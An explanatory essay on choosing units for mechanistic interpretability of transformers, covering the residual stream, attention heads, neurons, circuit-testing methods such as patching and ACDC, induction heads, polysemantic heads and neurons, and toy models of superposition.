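# Features or components: choosing the units for explaining how a transformer computes

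## The parts of a transformer and the question of units

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. Given a stretch of text, it scores every entry in its vocabulary as a possible next piece of that text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes such scores, much as an engineer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Their explanations have to describe the network in terms of parts. The architecture provides several, including attention heads and the neurons of the multilayer perceptrons, and early work on transformers mostly used those. Much later work instead uses features, which are properties of the text that the network represents, on the usual hypothesis, as directions in the space of its internal values. Choosing between these units requires some knowledge of how the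 network gets from text to scores.

### One token's path through the network

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. This vector, called the embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector the model carries at each token position from the first layer to the last. The residual stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

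The rest of the network is a stack of layers with two blocks each. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multilayer perceptron block, or MLP block, works on one position at a time. Neither block overwrites the stream. Each computes a vector of the same length and adds it on, so that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, can write the whole of layer i in one line:

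r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r is the residual stream, a the output of the attention block, m the output of the MLP block, and r(0) the embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the MLP block's input as r(i−1) + a(i), which includes the output of the attention block in the same layer. After the last layer, L, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

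Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives a plain sum:

r(L) = r(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so the logit of any word is a sum of contributions, one from the embedding and one from each block. However, the model rescales the stream before each block and again before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the entire vector. The split is therefore exact only if we treat that factor as constant for a given input.

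Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing, and the blocks exchange information only through it. A block "reads" by multiplying the stream by one matrix and "writes" by adding the product of another. Multiplying an early block's writing matrix by a later block's reading matrix gives what they call virtual weights, which connect the two blocks directly even if they are many layers apart. Blocks can avoid disturbing one another by writing into different subspaces, and what a block has written stays in place unless a later block erases it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase information this way. The channel is also crowded, because an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer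 25 of a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons upstream as there are dimensions to carry their output, and as many again downstream.

The sum is linear in the outputs of the components, but not in other useful quantities, such as the input text or the stream at an earlier layer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* discusses a common experiment in which a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at some middle layer. In a linear network, the final stream would shift by v or by some simple function of v. In a transformer, every later block computes nonlinear functions of a changed input, so all the later terms of the sum change as well. The note also points out that even a network with no residual connections is, trivially, a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the last and zero on the others.

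That is a fair correction to loose descriptions of transformers as linear machines. One can still use the sum to calculate how much each component adds directly to a logit on a given input. This calculation leaves out what a component contributes through later components, and measuring that requires intervening on the network.

### What heads and neurons do

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Standard code stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products, so a(i) is itself a sum over heads.

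Each head has one set of weights for where it looks and another for what it copies. To settle where to look, the head turns the stream at the current position into a query vector, and the stream at every position so far into a key vector. The dot products of the query with the keys, after a softmax, give attention weights that add up to one. For the copying, the head multiplies the stream at each position by a value matrix and an output matrix, and then takes the weighted average:

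output at position i = sum over j of A(i,j) × x(j) × W_V × W_O

A(i,j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, x(j) is the stream at position j after rescaling, and the two W's are the value and output matrices. The copying is linear when the attention weights are fixed, but the weights depend nonlinearly on the stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear case from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain late heads attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy that name towards the output.

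An MLP block similarly splits into neurons, each with a reading vector w_in and a writing vector w_out. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream x with its reading vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function g, which gives its activation, n = g(x · w_in). It then adds n × w_out to the stream. (Many recent models use a gated variant, in which the activation is the product of two such dot products, only one of them passed through g.) The reading vector works as a pattern detector and the writing vector as the response to the pattern. Papers differ in what they call a neuron. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the units that causal studies use, applies the word to any single coordinate of any activation vector, including the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for the values that come out of the MLP's nonlinearity.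 The narrower sense is better here because the two kinds of coordinate behave quite differently under rotation.

### Rotations and the privileged basis

If a toy two-dimensional stream holds the vector (3, 1) and a neuron's reading vector is (2, 1), the dot product of the two vectors is 7. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−1, 2). Every coordinate changes, but the dot product is still 7.

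The same manoeuvre works on a complete model. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, proves that the model computes the same logits if we rotate the embeddings and everything the blocks write, then undo the rotation wherever a block or the unembedding reads. Rescaling doesn't affect this result if it only divides by the vector's overall size, because a rotation preserves that size. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction with all entries equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. But folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices gives an equivalent model without it. The function that the model computes therefore doesn't favour the coordinates of the residual stream over any other set of perpendicular directions.

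Inside the MLP block, rotating the inputs to the nonlinearity and rotating back afterwards can change the result. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 2 and −1 and the nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The activations are (2, 0). Rotating the inputs by 90 degrees first gives (1, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). The result depends on the choice of coordinates because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately.

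A vector has a privileged basis when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, only the tokens (with the logits that score them), the attention weights and the MLP activations have one. The residual stream, queries, keys, values, and the outputs of heads and MLP blocks do not. There is therefore less reason to expect a coordinate of the residual stream to have a meaning of its own than to expect it of an MLP neuron. Even so, the same team found MLP neurons hard to interpret and suspected superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

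In trained models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take on enormous values, which should not happen if no coordinate is special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied models with 200 million parameters and found 20 to 60 of these outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer. Yet when they applied random rotations to a version whose rescaling is unaffected by rotation, the loss changed much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds, so the computation did not depend on the basis. They suspected that the outliers come from the optimiser, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the axes as special during training. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this by showing that a 12-million-parameter model trained with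 plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam has no privileged basis. The outliers therefore seem to be a by-product of training and do not undermine the argument from rotation.

### Circuits and the tests for them

An explanation usually takes the form of a circuit, a small subgraph of the model's computation that produces some behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of vision models, originally defined the nodes of a circuit as features and the edges as the weights between them. Wang and colleagues kept the idea but used attention heads as nodes, and noted that this made their circuits coarser. The tests for a circuit are much the same whichever nodes are used.

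They all rely on interventions. Ablation replaces a node's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the value the node takes on some other input. In both cases, the rest of the model runs as normal, and researchers compare the output before and after the change. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, possibly because later nodes rely on a node's average output as a constant. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the wider objection that both zeros and averages push the network into states it would never reach on real text. This objection is the argument for patching.

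Activation patching can give different results depending on whether we corrupt nodes in a normal run or restore them in a corrupted one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example in which node C is active only when A and B both are. Corrupting one node at a time shows that all three matter, but when restoring one at a time, only C brings the output back. In the paper's mirror-image example, C needs only one of A and B, and restoring one node at a time finds all three.

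Arora and colleagues test whether models make verbs agree with their subjects. The next word should be "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They measure success as the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this difference is 5.0 for the intact model on "The parents", and that one neuron has activation 2.0 there and 0.5 on "The parent". If patching the 0.5 activation into the run on "The parents" lowers the difference to 4.5, the neuron's effect is 0.5.

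Patching every neuron requires a separate run of the model for each one. Attribution estimates the effects with less computation. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation, here 1.5, by the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes when that activation changes slightly. With a gradient of 0.4, the estimate is 0.6. It is off by 0.1 because it assumes a linear response, while the model's true response is nonlinear. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons, which is why nearly everyone working with large numbers of nodes uses some version of the method. Mueller and colleagues caution that such estimates are not strictly causal and not always accurate, so a circuit selected by attribution still needs to be tested by actual ablation.

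For that test, ablate different sets of nodes and record the logit difference each time:

| Nodes left intact | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All of them | 5.0 |
| None | 1.0 |
| Only the circuit | 4.6 |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.8 |

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left, which here is (4.6 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.9. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed, which here is (1.8 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.2. On this definition, which Arora and colleagues use, a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, somewhat confusingly, a completeness of 0. *Query Circuits* (2025) treats the two measures as tests of whether the circuit is sufficient and whether it is necessary.

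If a model has two parallel routes to the same answer, a circuit that contains one of them scores 1 on faithfulness. It also scores 1 on completeness, because the other route still produces the answer without it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a separate measure of necessity, which reaches 1 when patching the circuit reduces performance as much as patching everything. Wang and colleagues had used a stricter definition of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any subset of the circuit's nodes is removed from both. Their circuit in GPT-2 small achieved 87 percent of the model's logit difference of 3.56, but a targeted search found subsets whose removal produced a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model.

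### What should the nodes be?

None of these scores determines what should count as a node. A circuit containing every block in the model is perfectly faithful and complete but explains nothing. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the problem to reverse-engineering a program from the raw contents of its memory. The memory becomes intelligible only after one divides it into variables that can be understood separately, and the boundaries between them are not marked.

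Researchers have four main candidates for the unit in which to explain a transformer's behaviour: whole blocks, attention heads, neurons, and directions in activation space. Blocks are the coarsest, with one attention block and one MLP block in each layer. Attention blocks divide into heads, and MLP blocks divide far more finely into neurons. The architecture defines the blocks, heads and neurons, so a researcher can list them and test them one by one. But activation space has infinitely many directions, and finding the ones that matter usually requires training another model, such as a classifier or an autoencoder, on the transformer's activations.

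## Attention heads and whole blocks as units: what they explained and where they fell short

The first detailed accounts of how language models compute their outputs used attention heads as units. A model has few enough heads for researchers to test them one at a time, and the attention weights show which tokens each head draws on. The approach looked promising after researchers discovered a mechanism for repeating patterns, which appears in models of many sizes, and a circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to finish a sentence.

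### Induction heads

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The next word is plausibly "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" last time. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues discovered in two-layer models without MLP blocks, produce this prediction with the help of a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that previous token, so the residual stream at "sat" contains the information that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head forms a query that matches keys carrying this information. It therefore attends to "sat" and copies it, which raises the logit for "sat".

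The induction mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's logit.

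"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that induction heads might be behind most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. The paper measures this as the difference in prediction error between the 50th token and the 500th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (One nat of log-probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change, as the mechanism predicts, because they have no earlier head to supply the record of the previous token. Altering one-layer models so that each key could include some of the previous token's key improved their in-context learning too.

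Ablation gives more direct evidence. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and they acknowledge that another ability that arose at the same time could explain the correlation there. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) fills part of this gap by setting the output of all induction heads to zero in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On sequences they had to learn from the prompt, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. The sequences were synthetic, so this is better evidence about pattern completion than about in-context learning in general.

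### A circuit for choosing a name

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model has to detect that "John" occurs twice and produce the other name. To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the route to the logits that passes through no other head, rather than for everything downstream as ordinary patching does. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no right answer.

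This search produced 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

| Class of head | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
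| S-inhibition | last word | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | last word | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | last word | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | last word | varies | Takes over if the name movers stop working |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, here John. The S-inhibition heads pass information into the queries of the name movers, so they affect the answer by changing where the name movers attend. This information is mostly the position of the first "John". Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with signals that pointed to a different position had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8 percent.

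Wang and colleagues also tested separately whether the name movers copy names. They passed each name through a head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name, and checked which tokens the result favoured. The input name was among the top five in over 95 percent of cases, compared with under 20 percent for an average head.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then a second mention of Mary should make it err more often. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small favour the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

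The circuit's 87 percent faithfulness is less informative than it sounds, because a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads matched the model's logit difference about as well. Only completeness tests showed what the smaller circuit lacked. The explanation also leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any single MLP block after the first left the model performing well, but removing all of those blocks made it unable to do the task. They therefore matter collectively, but ablating whole blocks doesn't reveal what they contribute.

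The study also did not establish what the position signal encodes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it mostly encodes whether the repeated name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John". When they changed all the names and shifted their positions but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the signal still had 93 percent of its effect. When they only replaced "and" with "alongside", it had 43 percent. The idea came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few elements of a large learned dictionary, although the tests did not use one. The original analysis had correctly identified the heads that carry the signal, but the idea of what it encodes came from studying these dictionary elements, which are finer units than heads.

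### Automating the search

Finding a circuit this way takes a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates much of it. It starts with a graph of all the heads and MLP blocks, in which an edge connects each component to every later one that can read its output. It then works backwards from the logits, patching one edge at a time with the activation from a corrupted prompt. If the output probabilities change by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

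ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge. Attribution patching instead applies the gradient estimate described earlier to edges, which scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest scores. This makes it feasible to analyze much larger models, but the scores are inaccurate wherever the model's response is far from linear.

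Both methods need a cut-off, and a more lenient one gives a larger circuit. Automation makes the search faster but doesn't change the units that make up the circuit, so if heads and blocks are poor units, the explanations will still be poor.

### Heads with several jobs

The most common complaint about heads is that many do different things on different inputs. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* describes a head whose role changes from one part of a prompt to another. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that removing such a head in an ablation experiment disrupts several functions at once, so the result shows that the head is important but not which function it served.

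To estimate how many heads do more than one job, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten dictionary elements that each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads contributed to most. Only 14 heads had ten closely related elements, which suggests that about 90 percent do at least two jobs. The researchers confirmed one case without the dictionary. Head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) copies digits from earlier in the text and also helps to complete web addresses. On test sets for each task, ablating it did more damage than ablating any other head in the layer.

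The 90 percent figure comes from an inspection which found that most of GPT-2's heads had more than one identifiable role. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead cites it as the share of heads that researchers had tried and failed to interpret. The figure is a rough estimate, since it rests on ten elements per head and on human judgements of whether they are related. For example, one person could describe a head that tracks the subject of a text as having one job, while another could count a separate job for every subject.

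An attention head that is active in varied contexts may have several unrelated jobs or one broad job. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 on a wide range of text and found what seem to be examples of both. One early head, which earlier work had studied for its role in tracking line width, does three unrelated things. It links newlines to earlier newlines, the fragments of long words to each other, and the two tokens that make up years such as 1776. Another head seemed to specialise in multiple-choice questions, but it probably finds and copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the correct answer to a question. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has a single job, though they are not fully convinced.

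Induction heads are the usual counterexample to the view that heads mix too many functions to be explained individually. On varied text, most of what they do looks like induction, though the matching is looser than the original definition implied. For example, one head in Haiku 3.5 attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. It matches on the vowel sound instead of an identical token, but copies exactly as in literal induction. This kind of finding corrects the description of the head's job without showing that the head has a second one.

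The circuit for choosing names contains a similar case. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 of GPT-2 small as a negative name mover because it seemed to work against the right answer. The effect was real, but the narrow task had suggested the wrong description of the head. *Copy Suppression* studies the head across the whole training distribution and finds that its main role is to lower the logit of a token that earlier layers predict when that token has already appeared in the text. This role accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's impact and explains its effect on the name task.

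Even a head with several unrelated jobs can be easier to work with than a neuron with several. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so later components can distinguish its meanings only by also reading from other neurons. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write to many directions and so keep its jobs separate. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. It might be possible to split such a head into several simpler ones, but Luger and colleagues know of no automatic way to do this and have not yet split their three-job head.

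### Jobs that involve several heads

The opposite problem arises when one job involves several heads. The heads might all do the same thing, or each might contribute a fragment that makes sense only in combination with the others. Researchers call the second possibility attention superposition.

Some heads that look like duplicates behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text, while head 5.5 needs only one. When they altered real examples so that only the last token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

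Attention superposition is harder to establish, but *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* gives a reason to expect it. What a head copies from a token depends only on that token and how strongly the head attends to it. If the right output depends on a combination of earlier tokens, several heads may have to attend to different tokens and produce outputs that reinforce or cancel one another. He et al. also cite a constructed example in which two heads implement five distinct attention patterns.

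For real models, researchers trained a replacement for the attention layers, made of thousands of simpler heads that each write along a single direction. About 25 percent of these simpler heads corresponded to work spread over several of the original heads. But in their example, the work of predicting "you" by induction is split almost equally between two induction heads. Each can be understood by itself, so this looks more like shared work than superposition in the strict sense. Luger and colleagues, who exclude such cases, wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model.

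*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that the question is hard because nobody knows in advance which features and computations a language model uses. A head that seems uninterpretable might perform several computations or only part of one, and its attention pattern alone doesn't show which.

Some heads can also take over a task when the heads that usually do it fail. Wang and colleagues found this when they removed all the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over. Before the removal, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while others had done something different, such as attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout is the cause, because this training method disables random parts of the network and so favors networks with substitutes.

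Compensation makes ablation results misleading, because ablation measures the effect of losing a component after the rest of the model has adjusted. Anyone who had simply removed the name movers would have concluded that they hardly matter. The same problem would arise with neurons or features if the model had substitutes for them.

### Circuits without a clear edge

Researchers looking for a circuit often find that components decline gradually in importance, so each one they add explains a little more. They hope to find a few components that account for a behaviour and many that don't matter. The docstring circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance, although its discoverers believe they found most of the core mechanism. In the circuit for choosing names, some of the 26 heads contribute only about 1 percent of the logit difference.

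Some researchers infer that heads and blocks are the wrong units. If the model's real parts are spread across heads, each part will show up as small contributions from many heads, and the list of heads will have no natural end. But the model may actually reach its answer by adding many small contributions, in which case the list would stay long whichever units we used.

The most detailed test so far is *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studied three models with three to four billion parameters. The prompts label example sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence to label. In the paper's account, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the residual stream at its label. When the model answers, about ninety later heads, called readers, attend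 to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. Another two dozen heads suppress the most recent label, which stops the model from repeating it.

Some steps do depend mainly on a few heads. In Qwen3-4B, two heads account for 40 percent of the effect of replacing the new sentence with one of the other class, and sixteen detect whether any label has occurred twice. But no single reader head is essential. Removing the most important one lowers the margin (the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one) by only 0.09 nats. Removing twenty reader heads together lowers it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers has almost no effect.

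For steps like this, Gao and Gao describe a population by the direction or subspace it reads or writes, rather than by a minimal set of heads. They then test whether that subspace matters more than a random one of the same size. For example, they identified the directions that the reader heads use to compare the new sentence with the stored classes. These directions contain 64 percent of the output of the two heads that classify the new sentence, while a random subspace contains 4 percent.

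One explanation for why the computation is distributed over such large populations of heads is that each head can change the logits only slightly. No head in Qwen3-4B adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. A single reader's attention pattern already distinguishes the two classes, though weakly. On this view, many contributions would have to be added up whichever units were chosen.

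Their follow-up experiment shows that this is only part of the explanation. If individual readers lacked only strength, amplifying a few should make up for losing the others. Removing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on one set of labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four still left the margin 0.46 nats below normal, and multiplying by eight made it worse. The other readers evidently carry information that these three do not.

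The circuit also has no fixed boundary. An initial set of 79 heads preserved about 60 percent of the margin. When the labels were meaningful words, the search found 110 more heads, which had barely mattered with arbitrary labels. All 189 together, roughly a sixth of the model's heads, produced a larger margin than the intact model, because the excluded heads include many that reduce the margin. The test replaced heads only at the final position and left the rest of the prompt to the full model, so it doesn't test how the classes come to be stored at earlier positions. The results also depended on what replaced the excluded heads. When the replacements were averages from ordinary text instead of similar prompts, the named heads preserved none of the margin, and a random set did no worse.

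These findings support a limited version of the claim that heads are the wrong units. Many heads store the class of a sentence, and none accounts for more than 5 percent of the effect, but they all write along the same direction for a given task. That direction describes what the model stores much more briefly than a list of twenty heads. Models that follow the same overall procedure also divide the work among heads differently. Qwen3-4B relies on two heads to classify the new sentence, while the other two models use many.

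Naming the direction doesn't explain how the model computes it. Twenty heads each do part of that computation, and the failed attempt to replace seventeen readers suggests that their contributions are not interchangeable. A long list of heads is therefore compatible with either hypothesis. Showing that the list is long because of the choice of units would require finding different units that give a smaller but equally faithful circuit for the same behaviour.

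## Why one neuron can respond to many things

MLP neurons are much finer units than attention heads, and their privileged basis gives some reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. In InceptionV1, an image-classification network, Olah and colleagues found neurons that do, such as those that detect curves at a particular angle. After thousands of hours of study, they believed that most neurons were understandable, but they also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things.

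### Neurons with unrelated triggers

The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers used feature visualization to test whether the neuron was detecting a single subtle pattern shared by cats and cars. This method adjusts an image until the neuron responds strongly, so everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation. The results contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared pattern.

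*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation that one neuron can respond to several types of feature back to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, which was mainly about such neurons. If those types are related, the neuron may just have one broad function. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues contrast a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons with one that responds to dice and poetry. Only the second is polysemantic, though they admit that the distinction is subjective.

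Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to look for both kinds of neuron in Pythia, a family of open language models. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe uses only a few neurons, or just one. The researchers chose 21 compound terms, such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose meanings differ from those of their two words taken separately. They then looked for neurons whose activations distinguished each term from other word pairs containing one of its words. Many neurons did so almost perfectly, so this test alone could suggest that a neuron was dedicated to "prime factors". On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons activated for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

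Interpreting a neuron from the inputs that activate it most strongly, the usual shortcut, would have given a different wrong answer. Across ten billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of one "prime factors" neuron were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also found the opposite problem, where a property the model represents doesn't show up in any single neuron. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a direction specific to Arabic script. When it is strongly active, the text is in that script 98 percent of the time. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of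 those examples contained it. The neuron whose activity best matched the direction responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part.

Gurnee and colleagues found some neurons in language models that seem to respond to only one kind of input, such as French text or code in the language Go. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest Pythia model raised the loss on French text by 8 percent and barely changed the loss on other text. But the researchers emphasise that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one kind of input, because a sufficiently rare second kind would not appear in any random sample.

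Polysemantic neurons make circuits especially hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered individually.

### Three features in two dimensions

Studying a single neuron can show that it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to many different things. The suspected cause is superposition, which is a property of a whole layer. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions can't all be at right angles, so some must overlap.

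Suppose a model has to store three features, A, B and C, in a plane. It can give them directions of length one that are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To store the features, the model multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature back, a later part of the model takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others, so every active feature lowers the readings for the other two. This disturbance is known as interference. A ReLU removes some of it:

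| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| A and B at strength 2 | (1, √3) | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three at strength 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A is active alone, the interference is all negative, and the ReLU recovers the features exactly. When A and B are both active, each lowers the other's reading by 1, so the ReLU recovers both at half strength. When all three are equally active, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

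The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If each feature is independently active on 1 percent of inputs, at least one of the others is active on only about 2 percent of the inputs where A is active. If each is active on half of all inputs, that figure rises to 75 percent.

Suppose a researcher studies this plane one coordinate at a time. The first coordinate goes up for A and down for B and C. The second doesn't respond to A, but it goes up for B and down for C. Both look polysemantic, and rotating the axes wouldn't help, because two axes can't line up with three directions. But anyone who knew the three directions could tell which feature was active.

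### What training does in a toy model

In this example, the directions were chosen by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone asking for them. Their model compresses n features into m dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, h is the compressed vector, and b is a set of learned offsets. Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction that the model gives to feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss

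L = sum over inputs and features of I_i × (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i determines how much an error in feature i costs.

When a model has two dimensions for five features of varying importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If they are always active, the model gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores the four most important features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five in the shape of a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle described above.

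None of this happens without the ReLU. The loss of a purely linear version behaves like

sum over i of I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + sum over i ≠ j of I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features, while the second penalises any overlap between their directions, whether positive or negative. With these two terms, the model gains nothing by representing more features than it has dimensions. If the model has a ReLU and a single feature is active at full strength, the penalty becomes I_j × ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)². Negative overlaps then add no penalty, and a negative offset can cancel small positive ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, compares decoders for two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all of their variance, while every linear decoder misses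 at least half.

The two-feature case is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose each feature is active with probability p and both have importance 1. The model could use its one dimension for one feature and always output the average value of the other. Its expected loss is the variance of the other feature, p/3 − p²/4. It could instead store the two features as opposites, with W = [1, −1]. This causes no error unless both are active, in which case the output for each is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is p²/3.

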